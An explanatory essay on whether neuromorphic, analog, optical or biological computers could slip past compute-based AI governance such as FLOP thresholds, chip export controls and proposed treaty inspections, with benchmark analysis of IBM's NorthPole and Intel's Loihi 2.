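# Could Neuromorphic, Analog, Optical or Biological Computing Escape AI Oversight Based on Compute?

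## Why AI oversight counts chips and operations

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware behind it. *Compute* means either the computing work of training or running an AI, or the hardware capacity to do that work. Some regulators now base rules on the number of operations a developer uses to train an AI, and the United States restricts exports of the specialised chips that perform those operations. Some researchers want treaties under which inspectors would find and monitor such chips worldwide. All of these measures depend on AI using digital chips, which a handful of companies know how to make. Engineers and biologists are also building other kinds of computers that use pulses, analog currents, light or living neurons. If one of these computers could produce an AI with a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause mass harm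 or loss of human control, a regulator who counts chips and operations might miss it.

### Models, training and operations

Most current AI systems are neural networks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large collection of numbers (the parameters, or weights) in a particular arrangement (the architecture). The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets the values of the weights. To train a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with more text. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the computer runs it through the weights to produce an answer.

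Both processes consist mostly of multiplying matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Passing 1,000 input numbers through a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. Few of these calculations depend on one another's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) have this design because chipmakers originally developed them to draw images. Researchers began training neural networks on them in earnest around 2010 to 2012. An accelerator is a digital chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

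A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP/s to its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an accelerator that can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a week, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s or nearly 17,000 of Nvidia's later H100s. Real training runs need more because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

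Regulators care about this number because it correlates with a model's ability. Researchers have found across many training runs that a model's prediction error falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as its training compute, data and parameter count all grow. Developers have acted on these findings, known as scaling laws, by using more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

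Specific skills improve less smoothly than the error falls. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could barely add or subtract, and performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Some models are also very capable with relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and Koessler therefore defend counting operations only as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look.

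### Four properties of compute

A regulator could in principle act on other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms or skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of these because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can deny it to others) and quantifiable, and because it comes from a concentrated supply chain. Their ratings are judgements, but the pattern is clear enough:

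| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits, power lines and a lot of land. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.) The paper also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world held 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch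 AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. That search used public sources and covered only large sites, so an intelligence agency would presumably do better. Even so, it is easier for now to learn who owns the chips than where they are.

Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can deny others its use by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another. Once someone has published an algorithm, nobody can withhold it, and many people can use it at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

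Chips are also easy to quantify. Each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. US export officials score chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840.

The AI chip supply chain can be controlled at several chokepoints, which are steps that only a few firms can perform. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and TSMC also joins memory and logic into one package, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*.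 Four buyers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of that packaging capacity and memory supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*.

The four properties are features of 2020s silicon accelerators, not of computation in general. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the case for governing compute rests largely on facts that could change.

### The instruments

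Three kinds of policy use these properties. Training-compute thresholds apply a rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it. Export controls deny certain countries the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the United States began imposing such controls on China in October 2022. Proposed treaties would have inspectors locate clusters of chips and check what their owners run on them.

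The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and forbid any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stays within the hardware limit could break the training limit only very slowly. This calculation holds as long as H100-equivalents fully measure what a machine can do.

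### Five other kinds of computing

Neuromorphic computing uses chips modelled on the nervous system, which usually place memory beside the processing and have units that send brief pulses called spikes. In-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights. It is often analog, meaning that a continuous quantity such as a current represents a number. Optical computing uses light instead of electric currents, usually to multiply matrices. Biological computing uses living cells, which here means neurons grown on electrodes. Brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's activity from a scan of its structure, so it is more a different way to build a capable system than a different kind of hardware.

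Writers on compute governance have mostly set these kinds of computing aside. Sastry and colleagues (2024) wrote in a footnote that neuromorphic chips were mainly useful for inference and probably still needed the silicon supply chain in the short term, and that optical computing was mostly speculative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, leaves out neuromorphic, quantum and optical hardware and lists the omission among its limitations. By contrast, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) that thresholds in FLOP do not apply to chips that compute with spikes. They may be right that the unit does not fit these chips, but how much that matters depends on what the chips can do and how long the rules have to last.

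### Why duration matters

A regulator setting a threshold for the next five years can reasonably ignore hardware that exists only in laboratories and revise the rule if that changes. Some proposals would need rules that last much longer. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise expect that learning to build advanced AI safely might take decades of research. They also describe, and advise against, a project in which the US government races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. A state that wanted to keep such control for good would have to enforce a permanent AI monopoly, building the most capable systems itself and stopping everyone else from doing so. Barnett and Scher count the lock-in of a stable global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes to avoid,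 so some people might welcome a failure to enforce such a monopoly. Both a decades-long halt and a permanent monopoly would need rules that work on hardware their drafters never saw.

If there is a 1% chance each year that someone develops hardware outside the rules and the enforcers fail to catch up in time, an oversight regime has a 95% chance of lasting five years, 61% of lasting fifty, and 37% of lasting a century. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real figure would vary from year to year. But a risk that is negligible for a reporting requirement can be close to decisive for a permanent regime. Surprising hardware also need not be exotic. Someone listing AI hardware in 2000 would have had little reason to include graphics cards.

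The number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability also falls as algorithms improve, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰, which is less than a week's work for the single A100 in the earlier example. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold that long, and the draft treaty restricts AI research partly to stop it. While it does hold, an unconventional computer needs less computing power each year to reach the same capability, so it would not have to match a data centre of the 2020s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the requirement shrinks, the search for hidden sites fails before other parts of enforcement do, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

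The chokepoints for ordinary chips may not last either. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) takes the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will produce EUV machines commercially. China announced a breakthrough in October 2026, though Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that it was still far behind. A late-2030s date would leave about ten years of exclusive control, which is long for an export rule but far short of a permanent monopoly.

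Scher and colleagues defined AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards methods it didn't cover. They concede that a new approach needing fewer AI chips would probably force a revision and could make enforcement much harder. Their draft lets the head of a technical body change the compute thresholds immediately, but after thirty days the change needs approval from a council led by the United States and China. Before anyone could use this power, someone would have to notice the new approach and recognise it as a danger.

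## The argument that new hardware could slip past oversight

*The Looming Regulatory Gap*, a course project by Waggoner (2024), made an early version of the argument, warning that neuromorphic chips and quantum computers could make compute-based rules obsolete. Kashif and colleagues later made the argument about neuromorphic hardware in more detail. They added that some of these chips keep changing their own weights while in use, so an auditor's approval can soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues' concession about approaches that need fewer AI chips is more about new methods than new hardware.

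Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Oversight finds dangerous AI by counting operations and tracking chips.
2. Some other physical system could do the work that gives an AI a dangerous capability.
3. It could do that work at the necessary scale, and at a cost someone would pay.
4. Regulators would not count its work, would not be watching the factories that make it, or would not notice it in use.
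5. They could not amend the rules in time.

The argument needs all five, and writers who set such hardware aside rarely discuss more than the first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and limiting AI hardware, refers readers to Kashif and colleagues for neuromorphic chips and says only that researchers have explored the implications of quantum and optical hardware less. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting controls to AI chips, partly to spare consumers. That seems sensible for now, but it would exempt new hardware that nobody yet considers an AI chip.

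### Does counting find dangerous AI?

The first premise slightly understates what the more ambitious proposals cover. Scher and colleagues would also have governments interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so an agency could monitor them as well as the chips. Anyone designing a new kind of AI computer would presumably need to hire some of these people, along with hardware specialists, who are also scarce. These checks could therefore work even if the new computer isn't listed in any chip registry.

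*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has built an independent technical way to check those figures.

Counting operations can also miss capable models that run on ordinary chips. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models. The company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). So premise 1 fairly describes how regulators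 look for dangerous AI, though they may not find all of it that way. How much it would matter if counting failed depends on whether another method, such as testing a model's abilities directly, can replace it.

### Making a model and running one

The usual evidence for premise 2 is the human brain, which supports general intelligence on about 20 watts and without floating-point arithmetic, so accelerators can't be the only physical systems capable of it. But nobody knows how to manufacture a brain, and what evolution did over hundreds of millions of years is weak evidence of what engineers can do in ten or fifty. The benchmark that Kashif and colleagues rely on is limited in a different way, because its neuromorphic chips ran a language model that had already been trained. Better evidence would be an unconventional machine that learned something difficult from scratch, or a brain emulation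 that behaved like the original.

Training is harder than inference for most unusual hardware, because the computer has to store intermediate results and repeatedly make tiny changes to billions of weights. A device that cannot adjust its weights precisely, or that wears out when it rewrites them, may be useless for training even if it is good at inference.

Hardware of that sort cannot produce a new model, but it can run a copy of an existing one. A finished model is a set of files that someone could steal or the developer could publish. For the largest models, these files can reach terabytes. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that this would take more invasive measures. Their draft concentrates on preventing anyone from training such a model.

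Running a model also takes much less computing than training one. Suppose a model uses 500 billion weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). It performs about two operations per weight, or a trillion per token. A hundred copies producing 100 tokens per second each would need 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is the nominal speed of about ten H100s. In practice the owner would need more, because the chips would spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Even so, an inference machine small enough to fit in a room could do a lot of work with a stolen model.

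The line between training and inference has also blurred. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, does not depend on this second stage. Yet the second stage can add a lot of capability. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Unconventional hardware could in principle do this inference, leaving less work for ordinary accelerators.

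### How much computing would be enough?

The following calculation puts a number on premise 3. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a machine that performs 10²⁴ operations in a year must average 3.2 × 10¹⁶ per second. That takes 32 H100s at full speed, or 80 at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs. Its last column uses the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, which excludes cooling.

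| Operations in one year | Example | H100s at full use | H100s at 40% use | Power at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in the draft treaty | 32 | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 320 | 800 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 3,200 | 8,000 | 10 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 16,000 | 40,000 | 50 MW |

xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's records. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. Anthropic's biggest models may be in the same range as Grok 4. Anthropic's statement covered only most of the year's releases, as a commenter noted in reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. A reasonable target for a machine meant to match the frontier of late 2026 is therefore 10²⁶ operations in a year, give or take a factor of several.

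Ordinary chips could do this on about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate is also the power draw of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. A new kind of computer that used a hundredth of the energy per operation would need 100 kilowatts, roughly the average draw of 80 American homes, and would probably escape a satellite search. It might still be too expensive to build, because even very efficient devices can be slow, and the owner would then need an enormous number of them.

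The main reason to doubt premise 3 is that conventional hardware keeps improving. One of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. A rival technology would have to catch up with an industry spending at that scale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even as better algorithms help everyone, whoever has more compute will very likely stay ahead.

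That answers the worry if the danger lies in having the most capable AI. It's less reassuring if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a hidden machine would only have to reach that level. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a machine that is a hundred times too weak today would be strong enough in a little over four years without any improvement to the hardware. So the measured speed, energy use, accuracy and cost of each technology matter a great deal, and so does how they are changing.

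### Three gaps

Premise 4 covers three separate failures. A measurement gap occurs when hardware does relevant work that the rule's unit does not count. A supply-chain gap occurs when someone can make the hardware without the factories, tools or materials that governments are watching. A detection gap occurs when the heat, power draw and other signs of hardware in use are too small for inspectors to find it.

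Each gap can occur without the others. For example, there would be only a measurement gap if a company ordered a million spiking chips from TSMC and installed them in a large data centre. Regulators could follow the order and see the building, but the official compute total would stay at zero if the chips performed no floating-point operations.

A country that made conventional accelerators entirely with its own tools would create a supply-chain gap in oversight, but no other gap. China is partway there. Huawei's Ascend chips are a domestic alternative to Nvidia's, though Chinese chipmakers still depend on some foreign equipment. One estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the largest AI data centre in the world. Researchers abroad could locate the site and express its capacity in the usual units, even though it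 does not run on American chips.

Even conventional hardware can go undetected. Eighty H100s come from a monitored factory and do arithmetic that is easy to count, but they draw only about 100 kilowatts, and the building that houses them looks like any other from outside. The draft treaty forbids such a cluster outside a monitored facility, but inspectors would have to learn of it from sales records or informants.

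How much one gap weakens oversight depends on the rule. A training-compute threshold fails if the measurement gap is large enough, even if the regulator knows about the factories and buildings. Export controls depend on the supply chain and on how they score each chip. A treaty with inspectors provides more than one way to detect a machine, and inspectors might find the imaginary data centre full of spiking chips through its electricity use. Premise 4 requires only one gap, but a machine might need two or three to escape such a treaty. The best reason to doubt that many of the candidates would have all three gaps is that they also rely on standard chip factories, memory and servers. People can check who makes each kind of hardware and how much power a large installation would draw.

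A chip can be quite unlike a GPU without opening any of these gaps. Google's TPUs, for example, do the same kind of digital matrix arithmetic as GPUs, TSMC makes them, and outsiders track them closely enough that Epoch AI could report a doubling of shipments in a single quarter. Cerebras, an American company, builds a processor out of a whole wafer of silicon instead of cutting it into hundreds of chips. TSMC makes these processors too, and their operations are just as easy to count. Other designers wire the weights of one model permanently into a chip's circuits. Such a chip can't train anything, but its operations per token can be calculated from the number of weights, and an ordinary foundry has to make it.

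Operation counts can be a poor measure of even conventional hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a cluster's real capacity for training also depends on how fast it can read memory and pass data between chips. They still prefer to count operations because the number is simpler and more consistent. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares hardware for inference by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. A regulator could use such an index to correct the score of an unusual digital chip, but a machine with no meaningful number of operations would have no score to correct.

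### Changing the rules

In principle, regulators can move fairly quickly. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which does not need approval from the full parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This deals well with better algorithms, but it works only if someone can state the new model's training compute in the old unit. For some kinds of hardware, the regulator would have to agree on a new unit first.

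Physical controls would take longer. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, and engineers have proposed turning these or similar devices into meters that an owner can't tamper with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A new type of chip might need its own meter, in which case much of that wait would begin again.

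On the other hand, new hardware is hard to introduce without warning. Manufacturers have to build factories or change the processes in existing ones, usually after years of prototypes, patents and investor presentations. Algorithms can arrive with much less warning, and no hardware programme could spread as fast as a published paper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress in one step. Premise 5 therefore depends on how long new kinds of computers have taken to get from the laboratory to mass production, and on whether anyone in government would be paying attention.

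### Smuggling, better algorithms and scattered training

People who doubt compute governance often do so for reasons that don't involve a new kind of computer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), for example, says that algorithmic adaptation, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. A smuggled H100 does the same arithmetic as a legal one, and the remedy is to keep better track of it.

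Better algorithms and distillation both let a developer do more with the same chips. In distillation, the developer trains a large model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller one. The large model might exceed a threshold but never be released, while the smaller one is sold and stays below the threshold. Governments could respond by lowering thresholds, counting both models' operations together or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restricting research.

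Developers can also spread training over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that the computers training one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It also cites a calculation that a developer could in theory have split the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 separate jobs. Cloud companies that do not share information would struggle to spot this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, so inspectors could still concentrate on data centres.

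Evidence for one of these arguments is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Anthropic's disclosure was about getting more out of ordinary chips. backslashN took it as really bad news for agreements that verify compute, which seems right, but it would be just as worrying if nobody ever built a useful optical or neuromorphic computer.

The arguments reinforce each other. For instance, training methods that tolerate slow connections might suit large numbers of weak, unusual machines. For the next few years, though, anyone trying to get around the rules would probably find it much easier to smuggle chips or improve algorithms than to invent a new computer. New hardware matters most under rules strict enough to close off those easier routes, and such rules would also give people the strongest reason to look for it.

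## Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are the unconventional computers most similar to the accelerators that regulators already track. The best-known ones are digital, ordinary chip factories can make them, and engineers have run small language models on at least two of them. But the term "neuromorphic" covers chips that work in quite different ways, and only some are hard to count.

### How a spiking neuron works

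At every step, a unit in an ordinary neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number, even when most of the inputs are close to zero. A spiking neuron instead keeps a running total and sends a single pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. It then lowers the total and starts again.

The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give an equation for it, which in simpler notation is:

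v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − θ·s(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the running total, x is the weighted input that arrives at each time step, and θ is the threshold. The output s is 1 if v has reached θ, and 0 otherwise. The factor λ is a little below 1, so the total leaks away if no input comes. If λ is 0.9, θ is 1, and the neuron receives 0.4 at every step, its total rises from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, and it fires. The next total is 0.9 × 1.084 − 1 + 0.4, or about 0.38. Some designs instead reset the total to zero after firing, which discards any excess above the threshold.

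This saves energy because a pulse is always 1, so the receiving neuron can add the connection's weight to its total without multiplying first. When a neuron doesn't fire, the chip does no arithmetic for it and doesn't fetch its weights from memory. Fetching weights often takes more energy than the arithmetic. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others and only 100 of them fire, the chip performs 100,000 additions. A GPU would normally perform a million multiplications and about as many additions.

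Pan and colleagues estimated the energy saving for a language model with 7 billion weights. On an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process, multiplying and adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 0.23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding an 8-bit weight takes 0.03. Their model sent an average of 1.13 spikes for each value, so the additions used 0.034 picojoules, about a seventh as much. That estimate covers only the arithmetic. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) later simulated a complete circuit for a successor model, and it drew slightly more than half the power of an ordinary 8-bit circuit. This nearly twofold saving is far smaller than the hundredfold saving that would hide a frontier training run from satellites.

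### Learning with spikes

Almost all current AI models use backpropagation to work out how far to shift each weight. The computer stores each layer's output, then works backwards from the error in the final output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Even a weight in the first layer therefore changes in response to an error at the other end of the network.

A local learning rule changes a connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. The best-known example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. For a connection from neuron A to neuron B, if A fires shortly before B, A may have helped make B fire, and the rule strengthens the connection. If A fires shortly after B, the rule weakens it. The change usually shrinks exponentially as the time between the two spikes grows. Such a rule suits neuromorphic hardware because the chip doesn't need to store every layer's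 output or send errors back through the network. But the activity of two neurons doesn't show whether the network's final answer was right, so a local rule can pick up patterns in its input but can't directly improve a model's next-word predictions.

Researchers can also train spiking networks with backpropagation, though with some difficulty. Backpropagation requires knowing how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly, but because spikes are all-or-nothing, a slight change nearly always has no effect. Researchers usually get around this by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training. Each time step also depends on the one before, so a GPU can't process all the steps at once. Pan and colleagues (2026) call conventional spiking neurons poorly suited to large-scale training. They say that the leak and the reset make training unstable, and that a fixed threshold leaves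 many neurons either silent or overactive.

### Spiking chips and NorthPole

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip with 120 cores, each of which has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip stores weights as 8-bit integers and transmits only non-zero messages. These messages are only loosely "spikes", because they can be numbers up to 32 bits long. The largest Loihi 2 machine is Intel's Hala Point, which holds 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, received it in 2024. In Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard called it a new level of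 experimentation and hoped it would be the start of large-scale neuromorphic computing.

SpiNNaker2, from TU Dresden and the University of Manchester, simulates spiking neurons in software on many small Arm processor cores. Zhejiang University in China develops the Darwin series of spiking chips. In 2025 it announced Darwin Monkey, a machine with more than two billion artificial neurons. That is more than Hala Point has, but neuron count is a poor guide to what a machine can do, because that depends heavily on how the connections are trained.

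People often call IBM's NorthPole neuromorphic too, but it does not use spikes. Its predecessor TrueNorth did, and NorthPole is about 4,000 times as fast, according to Maginative's *IBM Unveils NorthPole, A Breakthrough AI Chip Architecture Enabling Massive Efficiency Gains*. NorthPole still borrows from the brain by placing memory beside processing. It has 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory and a unit that multiplies matrices. Each clock cycle, a core performs 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers or 4,096 on 4-bit numbers. The chip also has a small floating-point unit.

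Kashif and colleagues describe NorthPole as event-driven and cite it as an example of hardware that learns continuously. IBM's own papers don't support either description. The chip only does inference, and its weights stay fixed once an operator has loaded them. This matters because Kashif and colleagues rely mainly on NorthPole's results in their case against FLOP thresholds.

### IBM's language-model test

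*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3-billion-parameter coding model running on 16 NorthPole cards in one server. Each of the model's 14 main layers ran on its own card, and the output layer was split between the other two. Every card kept its weights on the chip, so only a short list of numbers had to pass between cards. The system served 28 users at once and produced 28,356 tokens per second, while the cards drew 672 watts.

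This works out at 42 tokens per second per watt, about 73 times the figure for an H100 in its lowest-latency setting. The same paper gives results for other settings and other Nvidia GPUs, and the advantage is much smaller in some of them:

| Hardware | Users at once | Delay per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42.2 | |
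| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.78 | 9 times |
| A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 7.98 | 5 times |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19.2 | 2 times |

The number of users matters because a GPU keeps its weights in separate memory chips and has to read them again for every token. An H100 serving one user spends most of its time waiting for weights, but with 16 users it can use each weight 16 times per read. Most data centres serve many users at once, so the ninefold figure is a better guide than the 73-fold one. NorthPole was still faster for each user in every comparison, which is useful when a person or program is waiting for the answer.

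NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for both the weights and the values passing through the network. The GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit values, because IBM's team knew of no GPU software that could do the whole job in 4 bits. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of NorthPole's advantage to its fast on-chip memory and a smaller part to the lower precision. They also assumed that each GPU drew the same power at every setting, although an H100 with a single user probably draws less than the 700 watts they assigned it. On the other hand, GlobalFoundries made NorthPole on a 12-nanometre process, while the H100 uses a much newer 4-nanometre one, so a modern NorthPole would presumably do better.

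The 672 watts did not include the server's power. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) reports a measurement of 10 kilowatts for 84 cards and their servers, or about 119 watts per card. An H100 with its share of a data centre's equipment draws about 1,250 watts. If those figures held for the 2024 test, NorthPole's advantage would fall from ninefold to between fivefold and sixfold.

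The 2025 system is much larger, with 288 cards filling a rack. It performs 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and draws about 30 kilowatts. The rack can run three copies of Granite-3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion weights, and produce about 30,000 tokens per second in total. The compressed version of Granite did as well as the original across 19 benchmarks. DeBole and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b would need 440 cards in two racks, but they did not report running it.

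Memory is the main obstacle to running bigger models. The 288 cards together have about 55 gigabytes for weights and working data, less than the 80 gigabytes of a single H100. The same memory has to hold a record of each user's text, so each copy of Granite could serve 28 users with texts of about 2,000 tokens, but only 14 with texts twice as long. Frontier models accept inputs of up to a million tokens.

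NorthPole was still a research prototype in late 2025. In June 2026 Modha, who heads the project at IBM, reported that MIT Lincoln Laboratory was testing it in flight.

### Language models for spiking hardware

Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. The model's designers had eliminated matrix multiplication by restricting each weight to a constant, minus that constant, or zero, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates after every token, instead of using attention, the part of a transformer that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This suits a chip with little memory in each core.

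Each of the model's 24 blocks ran on its own chip. The chips together generated 41.5 tokens per second and used 0.4 joules per token. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, generated about 13 to 15 tokens per second and used 0.7 to 1.2 joules per token. Abreu and colleagues had also projected 0.06 joules per token for the full model from measurements of one chip. The multi-chip machine used about seven times that much, which is a good reason for caution about other projections from a single device.

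An H100 running the same model outperformed Loihi 2 when the H100 could process many tokens at once. It read a 16,000-token text almost 13 times as fast and used a quarter of the energy per token. Training is more like reading than generating text, because the computer already has the whole text and can process its tokens together. So even if engineers found a way to run backpropagation on Loihi 2, these results give little reason to expect it to train models more efficiently than a GPU.

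The SpikingBrain team, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, converted Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open model from Alibaba, into a spiking model instead of training one from scratch. They did this on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. To make the conversion practical, they removed the leak and let the threshold adapt to the size of the values. They also replaced each series of pulses with the number of pulses the neuron would have sent. A GPU can handle that number in one step, and a neuromorphic chip could later turn it back into pulses. The team has published results from GPUs, an ordinary processor and circuit simulations, but none from a neuromorphic chip.

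| Model | Weights | Origin | Hardware it ran on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication-free model | 0.37 billion | Trained on GPUs | 24 Loihi 2 chips | 39.6% on six tests |
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | Converted from Qwen2.5-7B | GPUs | 65.5% on MMLU |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion | Converted from Qwen2.5-7B | GPUs | 70.8% on MMLU |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | 5 billion | Converted from Qwen3-4B | GPUs | 69.0% on MMLU, without spikes |
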